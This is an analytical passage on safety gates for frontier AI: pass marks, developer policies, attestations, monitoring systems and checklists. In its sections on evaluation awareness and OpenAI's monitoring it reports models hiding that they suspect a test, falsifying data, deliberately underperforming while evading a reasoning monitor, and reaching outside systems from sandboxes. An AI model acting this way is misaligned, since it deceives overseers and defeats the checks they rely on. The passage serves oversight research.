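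People who misuse a model can try more than once. If each attempt has a 5.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.942^10, or about 45%. In a hundred attempts, it is more than 99%. So a model could pass all 50 trials and still give someone who makes ten attempts an almost 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

This is the highest rate consistent with the data, and the true rate may well be zero. But a developer that promises to rule out a capability has to plan for the highest rate it hasn't excluded. Testers would need about 585 trials with no successes to bring the ten-attempt figure down to 5%. Running that many trials is easy for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take a model a day or more.

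The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the test resembles real conditions. If the model fails because it lacks some fact, it may fail all ten times, and 45% is too high. If an attacker learns from each failure or has better tools than the testers, 45% could be too low. A usable pass mark therefore specifies the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed as well as the score.

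### When an old result stops counting

A test result applies to one version of a model, used in the ways people knew about at the time. When engineers change approved aircraft software, they work out which parts the change affects and retest those. Further training can alter every weight in a neural network, so an AI developer has no equivalent way to limit retesting and must decide when to rerun the full set of tests.

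In 2024 Anthropic tested new models, including partway through training, once they had used four times as much computing power as the last model it had tested. It also retested its best model every three months, because later fine-tuning can add abilities. Its policy called for a sixfold safety buffer so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Because the buffer was wider than the fourfold gap between tests, it should have prevented a model from becoming dangerous unnoticed between tests.

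These rules were unusually precise, and most of the lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 came from them. The policy called for tests to be both punctual and thorough but didn't specify which mattered more. Anthropic explained that the teams that finished three days late had used the time to get better performance out of the model. The testers who replaced the placeholder tasks thought the new ones better represented work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and the replacement broke the policy only on one reading of an ambiguous passage. Nobody had a method for confidently predicting the sixfold buffer, so the team used rough estimates.

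Only the fourth lapse, the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, was a simple omission. The other three came at least partly from requirements that were unclear, conflicting or impossible to meet. Employees who work under rules like that get used to interpreting them, and the habit can carry over to rules that are clear.

The new version of the policy, released with the disclosure, removed or loosened most of the requirements behind the lapses. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of later improvements, and it replaced the fixed buffer with an informal estimate. A cynic would say that Anthropic loosened the requirements because it had missed them. Its stated reason, that frequent testing had crowded out better testing, may also be true. An outsider would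 need the test results from before and after the change to know which reason matters more.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's assessment of Astra in August and September 2026 is the best public example of a developer deciding that a model has crossed one of its highest thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, so a finding of Critical immediately affects work inside the company.

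A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. Neither condition contains numbers, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how strong a target's defenses must be.

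On August 6, OpenAI found that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It responded by isolating Astra more strictly and monitoring all work in which Astra acted as an agent. By August 18, it was describing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. It decided on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

In those weeks the company was mostly replacing weak evidence with better evidence. The two tests it once used for the High level had already become too easy for recent models, which solved nearly everything in them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test that uses known flaws in a browser component, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. But OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training, which made the score less informative. In one task, the model failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded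 by recalling a different one. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (rated High) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
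| Breaking out of software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real products | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular is an outside security company. None of these results came with a stated pass mark, and a large improvement over a High model doesn't by itself make a model Critical. The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold came from OpenAI's own experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended. They could supervise the model but not give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The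 attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

Irregular's results were partly at odds with this. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. But seven is a small sample. If it is a fair sample of such challenges, the same calculation as before gives an upper bound of about 35% for the share that Astra could solve. One documented success against a hardened product also outweighs several failures elsewhere, because the question is whether the model can carry out such an attack at all.

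A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" systems, even counting the phones and databases in which Irregular found flaws. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, and I think most people who read the evidence would have done the same, because a mistaken clearance could seriously harm other people, whereas a mistaken finding of Critical would mainly cause delay and expense.

The finding raised the standard for safeguards but did not block the release, which depended on a separate judgment by OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were sufficient. This part of the gate is much vaguer, because the announcement gave no minimum that Astra had to reach. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and that there are other layers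 of protection in addition to the refusals. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI also didn't state the threshold for a test in which it cleared the model. Astra fixed about 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research, in a test of whether AI could speed up AI development. That was below the threshold for High, but outsiders can't tell whether Astra fell short by one bug or nine. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical.

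### Models that suspect a test

Unlike aircraft software, some AI models behave differently when they notice signs that they are being tested. Models increasingly notice these signs, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the grading script and reason about what the grader will reward. It reports that awareness rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behavior became more common, which suggests that ordinary test results make models look better than they are.

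By 2026 the rates were far higher. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for the previous model were 72% and 11%, so a tester who looked only for disclosed suspicion would have thought the problem was shrinking. In December the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening in the models it tested before release.

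Running more trials does not fix this. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran Astra through a simulated research task 10,000 times, and it falsified data in 17 runs. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 runs out of 100. With that many trials, chance is not a serious worry. But across Apollo's tests, Astra said it suspected a test in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, and Apollo had only three days for the work. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model. Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have noticed a test.

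A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered, correctly, that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before going out of bounds in real incidents.

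A developer that relies on a low score also has to consider whether the model might have failed on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. There's no evidence that Astra deliberately did badly in its real assessments.

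Evaluation awareness undermines results that let a model through a gate much more than results that stop it. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity rests on things it did, and a model can't fake a working attack on a browser. Its ratings of below High in AI research and below Critical in biology rest on things it did not do, so they are reliable only if it tried.

More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI took about 54,000 real tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each. Astra voiced suspicion in 9.6% of these, and it produced about half as many serious flags for misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference held when OpenAI dropped every case in which either model showed suspicion. However, that check covers only suspicion that the models write down. The AI Security Institute estimates that Astra can do far more thinking without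 writing than GPT-5.6 Sol, solving math problems about 31 minutes long this way, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI compares a test in which the model reasons about its graders to one whose questions the model saw in training. If developers took that comparison seriously, they would give each test a limit on how much the model can reason about its graders, as well as a pass mark. If a model exceeded that limit, its result would count as neither a pass nor a fail, and the developers would need a better test.

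### A mark or an argument

Anthropic has gradually moved away from fixed tests. In May 2024, it defended its practice of specifying intolerable results in advance. It argued that clear commitments help prevent production pressure from loosening the standard, although the pass marks may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". Five months later, it dropped the named tests. Version 2 of the policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

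In February 2026, Version 3 extended this approach from tests to safeguards. Earlier versions listed the controls required at each level of danger, but Anthropic came to see such lists as "overly rigid" for future models. The policy now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that, for example, its model won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it made this change because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

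In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic also concedes in the changelog that the threshold itself "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy defines it as AI doubling the rate of progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI abilities, not in researchers' productivity. If the inputs to progress normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. In July it revised the definition again, so that the threshold would not be crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

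Other fields have long used what Anthropic calls a strong argument, under the name "safety case." *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in the setting where people will use it. A safety case states an objective, breaks it into claims, gives evidence for each claim and sets the limits within which the argument holds. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities such an event would need, and the case expires once further training or better ways of using the model exceed a set allowance. The default is to treat a system as unsafe until the argument succeeds, which also blocks models whose danger is unknown. A rule that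 blocks only models already known to be dangerous would let those through.

In a safety case, the developer must show that a model scored below the threshold and explain why models below the threshold are safe, which a pass mark alone doesn't establish. Reviewers can then challenge the threat model behind that explanation. Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics blamed detailed design rules for encouraging companies to comply without thinking about whether the system was safe. Safety cases are partly a remedy for this means-ends decoupling.

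Under deadline pressure, a team can rewrite a weak safety case until it sounds better, whereas it would have to report missing a numerical mark. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. Anthropic recognizes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and that the best solution would be for outside parties to judge the arguments. Under its own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide whether the argument is adequate.

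The two methods work better together. A developer can fix a mark in advance and presume that a model is dangerous if its score goes beyond it. Only a written argument can overturn that presumption, which stays on the record even if it is overturned. This keeps the protection against pressure that Anthropic valued in 2024, while allowing for a mark that turns out to be wrong. OpenAI did something similar with Astra's biology results. The scores put the model at High, and only further laboratory evidence could lower that rating.

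Some promises still have neither a pass mark nor an argument. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behavior, and promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well aligned. It planned to explain its approach in the following months, but until it publishes the limit, people outside the company can't check whether a model has exceeded it.

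## Automated checks that block a build, a run or a release

Once a rule has a pass mark, a program can check the score against it and block the work if the score fails. Conventional software teams have relied on such programs for years, and AI developers could use the same components to protect a model's weights.

### From a proposed change to a refused merge

A software team keeps its official code on a main branch and builds the product from it. An engineer who wants to change the code edits a copy and proposes merging it. Continuous integration (CI) software then builds the product with the change included, runs the tests and reports a result for that version. The team protects the main branch and makes some of these checks compulsory, so the hosting service won't accept the merge until every required check passes. If the engineer edits the proposal, the tests have to run again.

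Suppose an engineer speeds up a payment program and accidentally changes how it rounds fractions of a cent. One of 2,000 tests fails, so the merge button stays disabled. The engineer can correct the code, change the test or find someone who can bypass the rule. Correcting the code is usually easiest, because the failure appears within minutes, while the engineer still remembers the change. Because the check is automatic, nobody has to confront a colleague.

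Small settings determine how strong this gate is. On GitHub, administrators can bypass a protected branch's rules unless someone turns this off. A required check that never reports a result blocks the merge, but a job skipped by a condition in its own script counts as a success. An engineer could therefore disable a required test with one line, perhaps by accident. Since tests are usually stored alongside the code they check, careful teams require a separate owner to approve any change to them.

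"Policy as code" extends the method from tests to rules. A company turns a handbook rule such as "we deploy only recently tested software" into a short program that takes the facts of a proposed deployment and returns "allow" or "deny". Anyone who loosens the rule has to propose the change under their own name, and the change history records the date. The company can also run a new rule against last year's releases before switching it on, to see whether it would have stopped any of them.

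After a merge, many teams send the new version to perhaps 1% of users first, compare its errors with the old version's, and then widen access in steps. If errors rise above a set level, the deployment software automatically restores the old version. This catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. In a service with a million conversations a day, one day at 1% covers 10,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing that day, but after full release it will occur about ten times a day. A rollback also can't recall information that a model has already given someone, or weights that people have downloaded.

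### Binding a test result to a model's weights

To gate a model in this way, a developer first has to identify it exactly. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different string. After a test, the evaluation software writes the hash and the result into a record, called an attestation, and signs it with a cryptographic key so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The system that loads models onto servers can then refuse any weights without a valid attestation, a check known as admission control.

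The record below is invented, but its 31% mark is the one OpenAI used for Astra's virology test.

```
weights:        sha256:9f2c...41ab
configuration:  sha256:77e0...c3d8  (tools, prompts, filters)
check:          virology troubleshooting, version 4
settings:       refusals counted as correct
clear if:       score below 31.0%
result:         27.4%
verdict:        clear
valid for:      release with standard safeguards
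issued:         2026-11-03
expires:        2027-02-01
signed by:      evaluation service, key 12
```

On November 10, an engineer asks to release the model. The deployment system computes the hash of the weights it is about to load and finds the matching record. It verifies the signature against a list of trusted keys, then checks the expiry date, the configuration and the intended use. Every check passes, so the model goes live.

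Two weeks later, the team trains the model slightly further to make its answers shorter. No test has failed, but the new weights have a new hash, and the system rejects them because it has no record for that hash. The evaluation service repeats the test and gets 33.8%. It signs a second record with the verdict "not clear", so the system still rejects the weights. The service should keep this record permanently. Otherwise, a team could repeat the test until it got a lucky score and present only that one.

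Suppose the new version also fixes a fault that attackers are exploiting. An executive decides to give it to 50 trusted customers for 72 hours while engineers add stricter safeguards. The executive leaves the failed test result unchanged and signs a separate record that names the test, the reason, the customers and the time limit. The system then serves the weights to those customers only, and stops after 72 hours unless someone signs again. The waiver therefore ends without anyone having to cancel it, which people tend to forget to do with ordinary waivers.

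A hash of the weights alone would miss some changes in risk. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its model reports at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Further training changes the weights, so their hash no longer matches the old record. Connecting a model to a company's email doesn't change the weights, so the example also includes a hash of the configuration.

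The hash is also sometimes too sensitive. Developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes the stored numbers but may barely change its behavior. The simplest solution is to test the compressed copy, which customers will use. During training, the weights change at every step, and a record can never match the current ones, so a gate at a checkpoint would need an allowance for further training, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' safety case.

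Parts of this system already exist. Companies routinely sign ordinary software, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing model files. The signature shows who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't include safety results. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a fuller record, a signed "release manifest" that combines capability tests, unresolved findings, thresholds, access controls, monitoring, rollback plans, approval and an expiry date.

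That design comes with proofs, including one that nobody can tamper with the records undetected if the signing keys stay safe. The accompanying experiment graded ten existing models on their replies to 84 requests each, so it doesn't show how the manifest would work in a company's release process. Eslamimehr also leaves out attackers who trick the people authorized to approve a release. Deadline pressure alone may lead those people to approve a bad release.

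### Freezing releases by formula

Google developed site reliability engineering to keep large online services running, and one of its rules halts feature releases when a service fails too often. A team agrees on how reliable its service has to be, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If the service handles 10 million requests over those four weeks, 10,000 of them may fail. A bad release that causes 7,000 failures leaves room for 3,000 more. Once the team has used up the budget, it stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the failures over the latest four weeks are back within the limit.

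When a service has used up its error budget (the amount of failure it is allowed), the sample policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) halts every change except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Teams negotiate the budget before anyone knows which release it will stop, so they are less likely to bend it to suit a favorite project. Developers also have a reason to be careful, because a bad release uses up budget they may want later. While some budget remains, they can take risks without arguing about each one.

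Error budgets suit small, frequent failures. An AI developer can't sensibly budget for catastrophes, but it could budget for lapses that make them more likely. Suppose it allowed 0.1% of tool-using runs to go unmonitored by mistake. In a month with 200,000 runs, it could miss 200, and the next miss would freeze new runs until engineers had repaired the monitoring. The computing system would have to count the lapses, because staff would have a reason to underreport them.

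A freeze also has to end in an orderly way. OpenAI described an outage that began after an automatic circuit breaker paused some of the software that assigns computers to models. Other software kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, which disrupted OpenAI's models for about 30 minutes. A team that has held back a month of releases may be tempted to ship them all at once on the first day after a freeze.

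### False alarms and the habit of overriding

Required checks sometimes block sound work. Suppose a build has to pass 40 independent checks, each of which wrongly fails 1% of sound builds. The chance that a sound build passes all of them is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the gate blocks about a third of sound builds.

Suppose also that 5 builds in 100 have a serious fault, which the checks always catch. The gate then blocks those 5 and about 31 of the 95 sound builds, so roughly six out of seven blocks are false alarms. An engineer who assumes a block is a mistake will usually be right, and will get used to rerunning the test or asking for a bypass.

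The 1% is realistic. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016), John Micco reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result, meaning the same code could both pass and fail. When a test went from passing to failing, flaky tests were involved 84% of the time.

Evidence on overridden alerts comes mostly from other fields. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the software often warns about drug combinations that doctors chose deliberately. But doctors who constantly dismiss alerts may also dismiss an important one.

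People ignore some kinds of warning more than others. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear because of a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Firefox users clicked through only a third of certificate warnings, perhaps partly because Firefox required more clicks to continue. Users of both browsers clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. How often people override a warning seems to depend on both its accuracy and the effort of overriding it.

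A team that wants to block at most 5% of sound builds can keep all 40 checks as requirements only if each wrongly fails no more than 0.13% of sound builds. If the team can't get that rate below 1%, it can require only five checks and should make the other 35 advisory. Rerunning failed checks can also reduce false failures. If a check has to fail twice to block a build, and its errors are independent, its false failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and 40 such checks together block only 0.4% of sound builds.

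Requiring a test to fail twice in a row can be harmful when the test checks an AI model for dangerous behavior. If a model misbehaves in half of all test runs, a single run catches it half the time, but this rule catches it only a quarter of the time. Developers should rerun a test because the test software crashed, never because the result was bad.

Adding more monitors increases the number of false alarms, and the extra monitors may catch fewer dangerous actions than expected. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action once in 8,000 cases. Eslamimehr also allows for a common weakness that could defeat every monitor at once. If that happens 1% of the time, the chance that all three miss can be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³, or about 1.01%, which is about 80 times the rate for independent mistakes. This upper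 bound stays above 1% however many similar monitors a developer adds.

A language model that monitors another language model may share its weaknesses. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

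An alarm's usefulness also depends on who can override it. OpenAI's monitor for long-running sessions can pause the model and prompt the user to look more closely. If the user thinks it was a false alarm, the work continues. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but the user deciding also wants the work finished. OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low in severity. To find out how often the monitor interrupts harmless work, a developer would have to replay ordinary sessions too.

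### What OpenAI made mandatory in 2026

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of an AI company attaching such conditions to its own research. When it tightened its rules after the Hugging Face breach, it immediately stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly soon it restored a more limited way to run code. OpenAI explained in August that it then reviewed its workloads (computing jobs such as training runs or evaluations) one by one to determine which could safely resume.

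| Class of work | Requirement in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring |
| Any other use of Astra with tools | Monitoring, added after the finding of August 7 |
| Work that runs code written by a model, or other untrusted code | Stronger isolation |
| Work with Astra or cyber models, and all other cyber-related work | The strictest security controls |

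Before the breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, so it had to guess correctly where the risk was. A program can largely apply the new categories by itself, since it can check which model a job loads and whether the job has tools. But people still have to decide whether a new model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. By November it was monitoring all output from frontier models in research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This leaves less room for misjudging where the risk is.

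In August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because engineers had not yet moved them to an environment that met the new requirements. The pause gave teams a reason to help with the security work. If OpenAI had let the runs continue and set a deadline for moving them, teams would have had a reason to ask for extensions. The company moved safety and alignment work first to reduce delays to that research.

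Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill for the inference it covers (inference is running a model to produce output). If monitored inference were a quarter of a company's total computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. A false alarm from a detector therefore uses some computing power but doesn't interrupt an engineer. Only a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert, which staff must clear within half an hour or pause the work.

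OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now connects every research workload that uses a model to produce output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next time the job requests output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine stores recent permissions in a temporary cache instead of checking afresh each time. If Control Room crashes, or someone disables it or tampers with it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. This covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

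Control Room is much harder to bypass than a rule researchers must remember to follow. 日本時事新聞 notes that it stops jobs in the shared infrastructure, so it works even on a program that a researcher wrote without a way to stop it. In September, before OpenAI announced the system, a monitor detected within 15 minutes that a training agent was sending questions to an outside chatbot. Someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

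As 凤凰网 describes it, however, Control Room refuses jobs that a person or system has marked for termination, so a job can start and continue unless it is marked. Admission control with attestations would block a job until it had a record showing that it met the conditions. A developer could combine the two by refusing any job without a valid safety record and stopping admitted jobs if a monitor later found a problem.

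### Clauses that no program can decide

A program can check whether a score is below 31%, a record has expired or a monitor is running, but not whether 31% was the right threshold. Tan distinguishes the soundness of a checker, which means it applies the formal condition correctly, from the fidelity of that condition to the original requirement. A checker can be sound even if the condition leaves out part of what the requirement meant.

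Several promises in safety policies divide in this way.

| Clause | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" risks | Every required test has a valid record below its mark | Whether the tests and marks are good enough |
| A developer must produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run | A signed document exists for this run | Whether its argument is convincing |
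| Anthropic must publish an analysis for a "significantly more capable" model | Scores have risen by more than a fixed amount | Whether the increase matters |
| A model is Critical if it can attack "many" well-defended systems | The number of successful attacks | How many is "many", and how strong the defenses were |

The documentation rule is still a proposal. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. If the company automated only the check that a document exists, teams would have a reason to produce one quickly, whether or not it was any good. The software would then enforce means-ends decoupling, in which teams follow the rule without necessarily doing the thinking about safety that it was meant to ensure.

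Software can also refer unclear evidence to a person. Tan demonstrated this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which he divided into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks on its first attempt. A later simulation gave favorable stress values, but Tan had already set a requirement for evidence that a finer simulation would give nearly the same values. Where that evidence was insufficient, the workflow referred the question to an engineer instead of recording a pass. The demonstration was small and led by its author, and Tan does not claim that it establishes the wing's safety or that the method saves time.

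An AI developer could do the same with a low score from a model that often suspected a test. A named person would review the evidence, and their signed decision would become another required record. That record would show who accepted the risk, but not whether they were right. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners rely too much on automated systems, and that training alone doesn't prevent it. A reviewer who sees that 39 of 40 checks have passed may not examine the last one closely.

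## Release checklists

Some release conditions need a person's judgment, and a developer can use a checklist to make sure that someone exercises it at the right time. A checklist is a short list of items that people confirm before work continues. It specifies when each condition is checked, exactly what has to be true, and who confirms it, details that a policy usually leaves open.

A hospital policy might require staff to protect patients from infection. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist turns this into a specific step, in which the team confirms aloud just before the first cut that the patient has had antibiotics within the past 60 minutes or doesn't need them.

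An AI developer could use such a pause for questions that no program can answer. For example, before anyone outside the company gets access, the person leading the release could ask whether anyone present has seen a result that worries them.

A surgical checklist is a procedure rather than a block, because a surgeon can physically operate without it. Surgery offers the best evidence of how much such a procedure achieves, because thousands of hospitals adopted nearly the same checklist and researchers counted the deaths before and after.

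### Eight hospitals that tried it

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from a university hospital in Seattle to a rural one in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses to go through part of the list before anesthesia, before the incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. In the second pause, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, the anesthesia staff raise concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile.

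The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%. Part of the reason was better use of antibiotics. Three hospitals had to start giving them in the operating room because delays were common on the wards. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics appropriately rose from 56% to 83%.

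Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps, and one hospital carried out all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped in ways that the six steps don't capture. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data (the Hawthorne effect). The results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the project either way. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so it can't separate these explanations.

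### Ontario makes it compulsory to report

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit, but it did not halve deaths as in the eight hospitals.

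Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the first three months and at least 98% after that. Each hospital assessed its own compliance. Typically a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, determined whether the team had completed the list. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* relays the doubts of Lucian Leape, the Harvard patient safety researcher who wrote the editorial accompanying the study.

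### Why the results differ

The most obvious suspicion is that the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly. Nobody has published observations of those teams from those months, but observers elsewhere often saw this happen. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations observed in five hospitals in Britain, where the checklist is also compulsory and hospital audits show high compliance. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87% of the operations, but they communicated all the required information in fewer than half. They attempted the final pause in only 9%. Another group of observers saw teams use the checklist as intended in 3% of cases, according to PSNet's *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist*.

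A checklist may show no benefit because teams don't fully complete it. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients in those operations. But teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is already in serious trouble, which weakens this evidence.

Ontario may also have introduced the checklist less thoroughly. Haynes and colleagues required a local leader and the administration's support at every hospital, and they visited each one. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational program or special intervention. Hospitals that adopted the checklist early, presumably the more enthusiastic ones, did no better than those that waited for the mandate.

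South Carolina tried a slower method, a voluntary twelve-step program in which hospitals adapted the checklist, tested it on a small scale, then watched and coached the teams that used it. Fourteen hospitals completed the program, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths*. A trade summary of the study puts their death rate at 3.38% before and 2.84% after, while the rate in the state's other 44 hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that finish a voluntary program like this are probably well run in other ways too, so we can't credit the checklist with the whole improvement.

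Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, which left less room for improvement, but this can't be the main reason the death rate fell so little. Most had day surgery, and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. Among patients who stayed in the hospital, though, 1.71% died before the checklist was introduced, slightly more than in the eight pilot hospitals, and the rate fell only to 1.58%.

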